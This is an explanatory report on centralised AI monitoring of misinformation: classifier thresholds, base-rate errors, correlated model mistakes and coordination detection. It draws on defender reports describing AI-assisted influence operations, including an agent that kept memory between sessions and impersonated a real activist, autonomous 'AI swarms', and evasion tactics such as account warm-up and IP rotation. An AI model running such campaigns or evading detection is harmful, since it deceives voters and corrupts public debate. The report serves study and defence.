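# Risks of centralised AI monitoring of information to counter misinformation

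## What is AI monitoring of information, and when is it concentrated?

AI monitoring of information is the use of machine-learning systems to scan public posts in bulk, classify which are false or manipulative, and trigger some response. Social media companies run such systems to enforce their own rules. Governments run them, or hire firms to run them, to track rumours during riots, epidemics and elections and to detect propaganda from hostile states. Monitoring overlaps with content moderation, which covers a platform's decisions to remove, demote, label or leave up users' posts. Monitoring is broader, because a ministry can watch a debate without removing anything and can pass its findings to a platform or the police.

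Automated systems now review content first on almost every large platform. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) write in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that the remaining human moderators review edge cases and appeals and, increasingly, label training data. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that by June 2026 AI handled half of all content review at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and that the company planned to reach 90% by the end of the year.

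### One post, three names

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent of the person spreading it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. An influence operation is a coordinated effort, often by a state and often through fake accounts, to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. To identify misinformation, a system has to determine whether content is false or misleading. Identifying disinformation also requires it to determine the spreader's motive, while identifying an influence operation requires it to find a pattern of coordinated and concealed activity.

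The same false post can be misinformation, disinformation or part of an influence operation, depending on who posts it and why. Suppose a post claims that the council knows the tap water is unsafe and is withholding the test results until after the election. It is misinformation if a resident writes it after misreading a notice about pipe repairs and believes it. It is disinformation if a man who sells water filters writes it after seeing results that show the water is safe. It is part of an influence operation if an office abroad uses forty accounts with invented names to paste it into local groups. A model that has only the text cannot tell these cases apart, because the wording is identical. The categories also overlap. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* relays Facebook's account of campaigns that recycled real people's posts to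 build an audience, and of real people who unwittingly shared memes that the operators had made.

Suppose the water turns out to be unsafe. The resident was right, but the forty accounts are still an influence operation. Gleicher (2019), who then led Facebook's cybersecurity policy, explained in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* that most of the content in such campaigns is not provably false and would be acceptable political talk if it came from genuine users. The company therefore acts on the deception about who is speaking. Meta's current rule, *Inauthentic Behavior*, still applies "agnostic of content or ideology".

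Officials do not use these words uniformly. Pamment, in *RESIST 3*, the UK government's handbook for its own communications staff, reserves "misinformation" for honest mistakes and adds "malinformation", meaning true material twisted to mislead. *National Security Online Information Team* (2024), a privacy notice from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) that covers the government's monitoring team, uses looser wording. It defines disinformation as information "deliberately created to cause harm". The drafters presumably took falsehood for granted, but read literally, the definition would cover an accurate post written to damage a minister. Pamment concedes that the categories are hard to tell apart in practice, and advises staff to watch how an account behaves, because a person who will discuss, correct or delete a false statement probably did not mean to mislead.

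### The path of a post through the system

The platform already has the tap-water post and its own data on the account, while a government has to collect this information from outside. DSIT's *Counter-Disinformation Data Platform* (2023) describes a prototype that collects content from public social media pages for analysts in several departments and usually keeps personal data for no more than three months. Outside monitors can see more of some platforms than others. Of the pieces of content that EEAS (2026), the European Union's diplomatic service, counted in the foreign manipulation incidents it logged during 2025, 88% were on X, partly because data from X is easier to get.

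Next comes a score. A classifier is a model that gives each post a score for belonging to a category, such as "false health claim", and a threshold is the score above which the system acts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out how a language model does the same job. The operator joins an instruction *I*, a policy *P* and the content *C* into a single prompt, which can also carry the account's name, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model then returns

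Pr(*y* = 1 | *I*, *P*, *C*),

the estimated probability that the post violates the policy. Say the answer is 0.83. With the threshold at 0.80 the post goes forward for action; at 0.90 nothing happens. Whoever sets that number decides how much borderline speech survives. And nothing in the input is a laboratory result. The score measures how well a post matches a written description of forbidden content, and a true post that sounds like a scare story can match it very well.

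A single post matters little to an analyst, so the system groups posts into "narratives", the broader stories they support. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) presents this as an alternative to fact-checking every post. A model converts thousands of posts into numerical representations of their themes, which researchers use to identify the common ones. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) compares several methods. In one, a language model extracts the claims from each document and software then clusters them. In another, the model takes four roles, including fact-checker and conspiracy researcher, and extracts up to three claims in each, on the premise that different perspectives reveal different arguments in the same text. If so, the analyst's choice of method partly determines which narratives the system finds. The tap-water post might be grouped under "officials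 conceal health dangers", along with fabrications and legitimate complaints.

Then someone has to work out who is behind it. According to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a cluster of accounts sharing the same complex story on two platforms at the same moment is a strong signal of inauthentic coordination. Pamment lists similar clues but warns that many of them also appear in legitimate debate. A residents' association that asks its members to copy and paste a complaint would produce a similar pattern. Naming the actor is even harder. Of 540 incidents in 2025, EEAS attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% remain unattributed, although they show signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks.

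The last step is to decide whether to act on a post, and how. The system may act automatically when a post scores above a certain threshold, or a reviewer may check it first. The mildest action is to add a label that gives context. Demotion leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people, and its author may never find out. Removal takes the post down, while geoblocking hides it only in one country. The author may also be referred to the police.

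A platform can carry out this whole process, up to making a report to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves some of the most serious steps for people, including final appeals against account closures and reports to law enforcement. A ministry may carry out only part of the process. DSIT says the UK team can send a platform links to posts that may break the platform's own rules, and the platform then decides what to do. The department made such referrals during the riots that followed the Southport stabbings of July 2024. It also says it makes no automated decisions with the data.

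Contractors do much of the work for both government and platforms. Global Strategy Network supplies the government with analysis of narratives, and Faculty develops the software for its data platform, according to a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2026, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). Meta long paid firms such as Accenture for human review, but in March 2026 it announced cuts to that outside work (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*).

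Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has a less direct role, overseeing platforms' duties under the Online Safety Act. According to *Beyond the Vote* (2026), which summarises a government letter, these duties include one requiring the largest platforms to look for state-linked disinformation and reduce users' exposure to it. *Burnham's Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience*, from the defence think tank RUSI, notes that DSIT's share of responsibility for the problem within government has moved to an enlarged culture and media department.

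### What language models changed

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) traces the development of moderation software. Early keyword filters caught exact matches, so users evaded them with minor alterations. Trained classifiers came next. People labelled examples according to a guideline and a model learned the pattern, so a new guideline in principle required new labels. A large language model can work without that dataset because the operator writes the policy directly into the prompt, the text that instructs the model.

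AI review is also far cheaper than human review. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) compared professional reviewers with six models at finding material that advertisers avoid, such as drugs or military conflict, in 1,500 social media videos. The human reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, while the cheapest models cost $25 to $28, or under two cents a video. The human reviewers were more accurate, with an F1 score of 0.98 against 0.91 for the best models (F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with the share of true cases caught). The price gap will probably hold up better than the accuracy result, because newer models have since replaced those tested and spotting alcohol in a video is easier than judging a claim about water.

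Moderation also covers more languages. Meta says it previously covered around 80, and that its new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online. Sources disagree about how well the models understand what people mean in those languages. Meta says they understand slang, emoji and regional code words. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that the models could reduce wrongful removals, but it lists sarcasm, humour and coded language among their known weaknesses. Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up. Meta replied that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans in its latest tests, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*.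 Both accounts could be accurate, because average performance can improve while results for irony in a small language get worse.

The most important political change may be that the rules are easier to rewrite. Neumann and colleagues point out that an operator can now reconfigure moderation by editing a sentence, whereas the older method required retraining a model. For example, if a policy forbids "false claims that drinking water is contaminated" and someone inserts "or unverified" after "false", the policy will also forbid a post about contaminated tap water that nobody has confirmed or disproved. Under the older method, that edit would normally have gone through many annotators, any of whom might have questioned it. Operators also have less exact control than it seems. Palla and colleagues warn that swapping paragraphs for bullet points can noticeably change a model's output, and that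 edits to a prompt are difficult to track, which hinders later audits.

### Three forms of concentration

Monitoring counts as concentrated when a few bodies, or a single shared model or channel, determine what the system flags and what happens as a result. A country can have any one of these forms of concentration without the others.

The simplest form of concentration is a single decision-maker. Meta applies the same standards to Facebook and Instagram, so one company decides what happens to the tap-water post on both. On the government side, Westminster Brief reports that an MP told the House of Commons in June 2026 that her committee and the Rycroft review had both recommended a statutory national counter-disinformation centre. She said France, Sweden and Ukraine already had one. Such a centre would centralise analysis and coordination, but it would concentrate decisions about speech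 only if it could also order removals, or if platforms came to follow its advice without checking it.

Companies can also make decisions separately but still depend on the same model or vendor. Several prominent platforms relied on Perspective API, a service for scoring online language, until it was withdrawn. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) links the withdrawal to the wider move towards language models. A flaw in a shared service affects every platform that uses it, so a post rejected on one site may also be rejected on the next. Perspective scored abusive language rather than accuracy, so it shows that platforms can depend on a shared service, but not that they have done so to monitor misinformation. Neumann and colleagues explain that language models are designed to rank their developer's instructions above those of the platform using them. The developer can therefore impose limits that platforms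 cannot override and that their users may never hear about.

The last form of concentration is a single channel between the people who flag posts and the people who remove them. If every request from police, ministries and local councils has to go through one office or portal, that office can stop bad requests and keep a single record for a court to inspect. But it can also send a bad request to every platform at once. The UK's monitoring team is only a weak example, because it refers posts to platforms but lets them decide what to do, and nothing in DSIT's notice makes it the only route.

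### Error, abuse and entrenchment

Suppose the tap-water post was true but was removed. The removal looks the same to outsiders whatever caused it, but the possible causes require different evidence and different remedies.

An AI system that removes a true post may do so by mistake, even though its operators wanted to remove only false posts. A post that the system wrongly flags is called a false positive. Because false posts are usually a small share of all posts, even an accurate model can produce many false positives. Better models, second reviewers and quick appeals all help. Researchers can measure the problem by reassessing a random sample of removed posts.

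The removal may also be deliberate abuse, by somebody who wanted the post gone because it embarrassed the council and used the misinformation rule as a pretext. A more accurate model would not prevent this, since it would find more of the critics. Vague categories make such abuse easier, and concentration reduces the number of people an abuser has to persuade. Brookings' *How AI can enable public surveillance* (2025) raised this concern about the US Department of Homeland Security, which had confirmed that it used digital tools to search the posts of visa and green-card applicants for "extremist" rhetoric, a term open to wide interpretation. People outside the system can abuse it too, through what Meta calls "mass reporting", the coordinated misuse of its complaint tools to get posts wrongly taken down. Abuse cannot be detected from an error rate, only from evidence of who asked for a removal,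 what reason they gave, and whether the mistakes fall mostly on one side of politics.

Entrenchment is a change that makes those who hold power, or the system itself, harder to remove. The council wins the election because too few voters heard about the test results. It then appoints the people who set the threshold, and they begin to class complaints about the monitoring as misinformation. Entrenchment can therefore prolong abuse that might otherwise have ended when an official left office. It is by far the hardest of these risks to demonstrate, because governments stay in power for many reasons at once. Even in China, where censorship is pervasive, it is difficult to separate the effect of monitoring from that of police, courts and party discipline.

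## What does central monitoring protect against, and does it work?

Most people who favour central monitoring know that it can go wrong, but they accept the risk because they think only a central monitor can detect a well-run influence operation. A single fake account looks like an ordinary person with strong opinions, and the company hosting it may hold only a fragment of the campaign. OpenAI, in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), found that hostile operators seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use more than one AI model. If an operator drafts articles with one company's chatbot, publishes them on his own websites and promotes them on X, each company has little evidence of the campaign, so somebody has to combine what they hold.

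Speed is another argument for central monitoring. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told reporters in August 2025 that campaigns were now running "at a speed, at a scale that we've never seen before", according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). Human reviewers cannot read at that rate. Between January and April 2026, automated systems took down 97% of the content that TikTok removed, and 99% of what AI removed came down before any user had reported it, according to company figures in EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*. Those figures cover all removed content, so they show how fast the systems work but don't measure how well they handle falsehoods.

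The newest worry is fake agreement. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that the danger of these swarms lies partly in their power to make a view look widely held. If forty accounts that appear to belong to residents complain furiously about the tap water, a councillor may conclude that the town is furious, even if she doubts any single account. Journalists and election monitors who use social media to gauge opinion can make the same mistake. If the forty accounts are fake, removing them silences no resident, so the case for monitoring as a defence appeals to people who would never want a ministry to rule on what is true.

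### How investigators detect coordination

Detection starts from traces that independent people rarely leave by accident. In one common method, software lists the links each account has shared and compares every pair of accounts. If accounts *i* and *j* shared *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ different links, and *n*ᵢⱼ of the links are the same, their similarity is

*s*ᵢⱼ = *n*ᵢⱼ / √(*n*ᵢ × *n*ⱼ).

Two accounts that each shared ten links, eight of them in common, have a similarity score of 0.8. Two neighbours who also shared ten links each, but only one in common, score 0.1. Analysts usually give more weight to obscure links, since many unconnected people may share the same BBC story, and they may count a match only when both posts appeared within a few minutes of each other. They then connect every pair that scores above some threshold, and coordinated groups show up as dense clusters. Analysts can compare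 wording in the same way, once a model has converted each post into numbers, and they can check a cluster against account histories, such as creation dates and idle periods. They can do all of this without knowing whether the posts are true.

On 11 September 2025 a set of news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how investigators at the company, which makes the Claude models, connected about 70 such sites by combining several clues. The sites shared hosting, and somebody in France had registered their domains within a ten-week period. Most of the 250 or more accounts that commented on the articles were created in June and July 2025. The investigators traced the sites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising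 agency.

Each of those clues has an innocent explanation. Newspapers run the same agency story at the same moment, and thousands of unrelated sites share a host, so the combination matters more than any single clue. The network also rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, so a system looking for one false claim or one political slant could easily have missed it.

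To establish deception as well as coordination, investigators need to know who is behind the accounts, and no single party holds all the evidence. DiResta (2026), who spent years analysing such campaigns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns and device information, while outside researchers can follow an operation across platforms. Even the platforms' technical data did not always show who ran a network or whether a government directed it. A central monitor with both kinds of evidence would do better than either group, but it would also hold the login records of a great many ordinary people.

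A finding by X in August 2026 shows the value and limits of suspending accounts for being fake rather than for what they post. *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that the company identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy, though the headline focuses on those posts. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) quotes X as saying that the 200 accounts could "manipulate a legitimate debate", and notes that many Americans already share the fears expressed in the posts. A filter aimed at the message would have caught real people worried about their electricity bills. Suspending fake accounts leaves those people's accounts untouched, but it does not stop a politician from dismissing them as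 dupes of Beijing.

### What defenders have found

AI companies now supply some of the most detailed evidence because they can watch operators draft their content. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine operations and rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One content stays in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure. The table lists six of the nine operations alongside a Chinese campaign from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

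| Operation | Size | Breakout category | How investigators found or traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic (Anthropic) | One Claude account behind a daily radio and online output | Four | Tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner |
| LKM Company's fake news sites (Anthropic) | About 70 sites, 70 matching X accounts, over 250 commenting accounts; at least 8,913 articles | Two | Anthropic's regional investigations; near-identical articles, shared hosting |
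| Commercial election platform aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) | About 1,000 fake X accounts | Two | Anthropic's internal detection |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions (Anthropic) | Three Claude accounts; output in at least six languages | Three | Anthropic's internal investigations |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League (Anthropic) | One person with 29 Claude accounts; at least 1,500 headlines | Three | Anthropic's internal investigations |
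| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya (Anthropic) | One person, posts in batches of 50 | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Chinese campaign on US tariffs and technology (OpenAI) | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts and linked X accounts | One | X accounts created in late 2025, with few followers, quoted the same post within hours |

Anthropic chose its most notable cases to report, so readers cannot use them to estimate how common such operations are or how many went unnoticed. OpenAI has its own interest in the subject, because part of the network it describes was spreading false claims that ChatGPT had leaked user data, and a related campaign opposed the data centres the company depends on.

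Even with those cautions, the pattern is informative. The operation with the highest rating worked through an FM radio station in Bangui, where a detector looking for clusters of fake social media accounts would have found little. Two of the seven operations came to light through tips from an outside group or a competitor. This supports the claim that investigators need to pool evidence, but it is a weaker argument for giving one body the power to remove content, because the evidence was shared between separate organisations that each made their own decision.

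The Malaysian case should worry anyone buying monitoring software, because the operators presented their platform as a tool against disinformation while using it to run fake accounts and fabricate dossiers on an opposition politician. They also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that they got one.

France has gone further than most democracies in giving this work to a state agency. VIGINUM, set up in 2021, looks for foreign digital interference. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, it was the first to identify the Pravda network, a large group of websites that appear independent but republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted 150 domains in the network, aimed at 49 countries, and 3.6 million articles published in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Like most figures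 in this field, these measure output rather than readership.

According to a summary by EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels-based research group, the French strategy for 2026 to 2030 strengthens VIGINUM's role and its capacity to attribute campaigns. It also includes enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU law on platforms' duties, and closer European cooperation. The strategy calls for work with civil society organisations as well, which matters because a government agency is not always the first to spot a campaign. Researchers at Clemson University recount in Lawfare that they spotted the Russian campaign now called Storm-1516 in late 2023, before Microsoft named it.

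### AI swarms

So far, people have directed most of these operations and used AI to write the text. The fear is that AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, will take over the directing too. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of such agents that keep lasting identities or roles, share information, adapt to the responses they get and work with some autonomy towards a shared influence objective. A thousand accounts reposting a central script on a schedule would not meet this definition.

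Schroeder and colleagues describe four levels of AI autonomy in influence operations. At the first, people use AI to write or translate posts. At the second, people still largely direct networks of distinct fake personas. At the third, AI agents change their messages and targets according to what gets attention, with less supervision. At the fourth, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. As of October 2026, the researchers had found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale.

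Anthropic's cases seem to fall mainly on the lower two levels. The Bangladeshi operator's program, which he named "fake_news_3.py", produced fixed batches of 15 headlines and three detailed stories. An operation linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, came closer to a swarm. Its shared agent kept memory files between sessions and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. It also impersonated a real activist in live conversations with his contacts. But people were still involved, because a committee approved material.

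A working swarm would weaken the clues that detection relies on. Old bot farms could be detected because they repeated themselves, but AI has made this less reliable, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). An agent can word every post differently and spread the posts over a week. Operators find it harder to hide their need for accounts, phone numbers and hosting, but they are trying. The Malaysian platform gave each account a warm-up period of normal-looking activity and kept renewing its IP address. Monitors would therefore need more private data and longer histories to find the same operation, which strengthens the case for centralisation but also increases the loss of privacy.

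Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that mix people and AI to appear before autonomous ones. A central team would generate messages with AI, and influencers, activists or ordinary supporters would select, edit and repost them. These people are real and may believe everything they post. In a detector's output, their accounts would form a cluster that closely resembles a well-organised party campaign. Somebody would have to decide whether the hidden help made it illegitimate, which is a political judgement even if it doesn't require ruling on whether the messages are true.

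Schroeder and colleagues point out that models' weakness in many African languages hampers attackers as well as monitors. But attackers can make up for it by hiring local speakers.

Some misinformation reaches people almost entirely without fake accounts. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Suspending the accounts that posted the video would not by itself correct the answers chatbots give voters in private.

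### Do influence operations change opinions or votes?

Most fake networks get little attention. In October 2022 Twitter released the posts of six that had targeted the US midterm elections, three of which it had linked to China and three to Iran. DiResta reports that 592,333 of their 705,864 tweets (84%) received no likes. People can read a tweet without liking it, so the figure understates exposure, but it supports her warning that evidence of effort "is not evidence of *impact*". Anthropic likewise found that most of the content it traced drew little or no authentic engagement, and that material carried by state broadcasters reached the most people.

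Storm-1516 is an exception. Its operators invent a story, pay or persuade influencers to repeat it, and wait for real users to pick it up. In an interview by Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explained how they measured the result. They followed 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his family. The stories contained words that people had rarely used about him, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers compared the share of X posts about Zelenskyy that contained the new word before and after each story appeared. In the week after its launch, a story accounted for an average of about 8% of X posts about him.

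This is probably the best evidence that such a campaign can work. However, a keyword count includes people who mock or debunk the story as well as people who believe it. The 11 stories were also well documented, and stories that attract little attention are less likely to be, so 8% may be higher than the campaign's usual result. Linvill argues that belief may not be the goal, because politicians react to what they think the public believes. At least one politician, US vice-president JD Vance, repeated a Storm-1516 fabrication, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

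Experiments come closer to measuring belief. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from DCWeekly, a Russian-backed site, published before and after it began using generative AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the study found that the site's output doubled while its articles remained as persuasive. A review of 24 randomised trials with over 33,000 participants, which EU DisinfoLab also summarises, found that people now often rate false AI-written text as more credible than true information. Talking to an AI may be even more persuasive than reading its text. *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research in which such conversations shifted voters' preferences between candidates.

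These results come from conditions that favour the persuader, since participants in an experiment read what the researcher gives them. On a real platform, the effect also depends on how many people the material reaches. As an invented example, suppose an election has five million voters, a campaign gets 2% of them to read its material properly, and one in a hundred of those readers changes their vote. That is 1,000 votes, enough to decide a very close race but too few to change the result of most others. Strong laboratory results and negligible real-world effects can therefore both be true.

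Direct evidence on how foreign influence campaigns affect votes is scarce. Eady and colleagues (2023) linked survey answers from the 2016 US election to what respondents could have seen on Twitter. They found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to Russian troll accounts, and that exposure had no meaningful relationship with changes in attitudes or voting. They studied one platform and an election that predates generative AI, so the result does not rule out an effect today. In October 2026, DiResta wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains in question. A year earlier, Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, had found less improvement in quality. In its report *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) recall that researchers expected more sophisticated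 deception from AI, but they document faster and larger production of content, which they call "AI slop" in the subtitle.

### Does removal reduce exposure or harm?

Companies publish how many accounts they removed, and sometimes how far the content had spread, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI estimates how many people would have seen it if the accounts had not been removed. For example, Anthropic banned the operator of the LKM network before its 70 imitation newspapers had built a real audience. The ban may have prevented one from forming, or the sites may never have attracted one anyway. Their low reach therefore doesn't prove that monitoring works or that it is unnecessary.

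For a platform, the timing of removal probably matters more than the number of accounts removed. Deleting tweets that nobody liked protects hardly anyone. Once real people are sincerely repeating a Storm-1516 story, deleting the accounts that planted it leaves those people's posts up. To stop the story at that stage, a monitor would have to remove or demote real people's posts for being false, and would lose the main advantage of looking for coordination. Removal is therefore likely to help most in the short period between the first planted post and the first genuine one, when investigators also have the least evidence.

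Operators also come back after they are removed. The man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, and OpenAI's tip about Kenya concerned somebody who had returned to its service after earlier misuse. Operators also get around legal bans. Despite EU sanctions, the German service of the Russian broadcaster RT still reaches millions of people through more than 20 copies of its website, according to EU DisinfoLab's summary of an investigation by the newsroom Correctiv. Removal may still raise an operator's costs, but AI has made replacement accounts and articles much cheaper.

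Platforms could learn much more about the effect of takedowns than they have published. They could compare how many genuine users saw similar networks that they happened to remove at different times. A randomised trial would give a clearer answer, but few companies would want to defend knowingly leaving a hostile campaign running before an election. The comparison should also include what happens after the takedown. Facebook suspended government-linked accounts during Uganda's 2021 election, as Schroeder and colleagues recount, and the authorities then blocked Facebook, which cut Ugandans off from genuine posts as well as fake ones.

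## How often do automated judgements about false content go wrong?

An accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the posts it flags if the posts it is looking for are rare. Suppose users publish one billion posts a day, and 0.1% of them, or one million, contain the kind of false claim that a monitor wants to find. The classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of all other posts. It therefore flags 950,000 posts correctly. But there are 999 million other posts, and 1% of them is 9.99 million. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is

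950,000 / (950,000 + 9,990,000) ≈ 8.7%.

More than nine in ten flagged posts don't belong to the category. In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of all posts that truly belong to the category), *s* is the share of those posts that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

As a rough rule, most flags for rare categories are right only if the false positive rate *f* is lower than the base rate. If engineers cut *f* from 1% to 0.01%, wrong flags fall to 99,900 a day and precision rises to about 90%. If the monitor is then used to find content that appears in only one post in 100,000, precision drops back to about 9%, because it produces only 9,500 correct flags a day alongside roughly 100,000 wrong ones.

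Narrow categories of false content tend to be rare. False health claims as a whole may be common, but few posts falsely claim that a particular town's council is hiding its water tests. The base rate can also change within hours. If a rumour makes up 1% of local posts during a riot, about half of the original classifier's flags are correct. A week later, when the rumour has faded, most of its flags are wrong again.

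Overall accuracy does not reveal these errors. The original classifier judges 99.0% of posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. A similar problem appears in the figures that companies must now publish under the EU's Digital Services Act. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content had 98.9% accuracy but only 0.15% recall, the share of violating posts that a system catches. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) lists both figures in a comparison of eight platforms.

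Platforms can combine several signals or send doubtful posts to a person, and they do not delete everything one classifier flags. But if each reviewer checked 500 posts a day, checking all 10.9 million flags in the example would take about 22,000 reviewers.

### What a higher threshold costs

An operator can reduce the number of wrong flags from the same classifier by raising the threshold. In an invented example, moving it from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01%, but also cuts the share of false posts caught from 95% to 60%. Wrong flags fall from 9.99 million to 99,900 a day, while missed false posts rise from 50,000 to 400,000.

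Which result is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *p* be the probability that a post is false, *h* the harm of leaving a false post up and *c* the harm of removing a legitimate one. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *ph*, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*. Removal is therefore the less harmful choice when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*).

The threshold should be 0.9 if a wrongful removal is nine times as bad as a missed falsehood, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. It can be lower for labels, which do less damage to an innocent author than removal does, and for claims that might kill somebody if they are false. An authoritarian government may give wrongful removals almost no weight (*c* close to zero), although they can deprive it of information about what its citizens think. The rule also assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities,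 so that nine in ten posts scored 0.9 are false.

In figures that Trujillo and colleagues compiled, Facebook reported that its automated systems had a precision of 96% and a recall of 52%, meaning they were nearly always right when they acted but missed almost half of the content that broke its rules. TikTok reported precision of about 98% and recall of about 94%. The companies calculated these figures themselves, for all their rules together, so the figures are weak evidence of how well either company handles false claims.

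### One mistake on ten platforms

Suppose ten platforms each wrongly remove a true claim 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the claim disappears from all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 1%.

The average number of wrongful removals is the same in both cases, so an error rate would not show the difference. The cases differ in whether the resident with the tap-water story can post it elsewhere. If she can still publish on nine other platforms, a journalist or a neighbour with better information may find her post, and the first platform may learn that its removal was a mistake.

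False claims are more likely to survive somewhere when platforms check them independently than when they share one model. If each of ten independent platforms catches 95% of false claims, all ten catch a given claim only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so it survives on at least one platform about 40% of the time. With a single shared model, it survives 5% of the time. This difference explains much of the appeal of a shared system, especially to a government that fears a single deadly rumour.

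Real systems lie between these extremes, but even a small proportion of shared errors makes it much more likely that a true claim will be removed everywhere. If only a tenth of each platform's mistakes come from a common fault, all ten platforms will remove about one true claim in a thousand. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the underlying problem in 2021. A scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judgements would. Equally accurate models often disagree about particular people, so the choice of a shared model can determine whose true posts get removed.

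Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from several helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The researchers also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms chose a model at random and interviewed the applicants it ranked in the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly.

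Some of this agreement would occur even if the models were independent. A weak applicant may deserve 20 rejections, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models may fail together because some questions are hard for any model. The result is the same either way for the author of a true post, but the remedy differs. A platform will gain little by switching vendors if the problem is that nobody has good evidence yet. These figures also come from exam questions, CVs and forecasts, which differ from rumours about drinking water, so they support the direction of the argument more than any particular number.

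Errors with a shared cause are easier to observe within one company. Meta keeps banks of images it has judged to break its rules, and software removes matching copies. One bank wrongly included a cartoon criticising police violence in Colombia. According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision on the case, 215 people appealed against the resulting removals and 98% of them won, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took up the case. A software fault can have a similar effect. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the company's false positives for a brief period in late 2025.

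### What platforms report about their own mistakes

In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had been removing millions of pieces of content a day, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes. He announced that Meta would require more confidence before removing a post.

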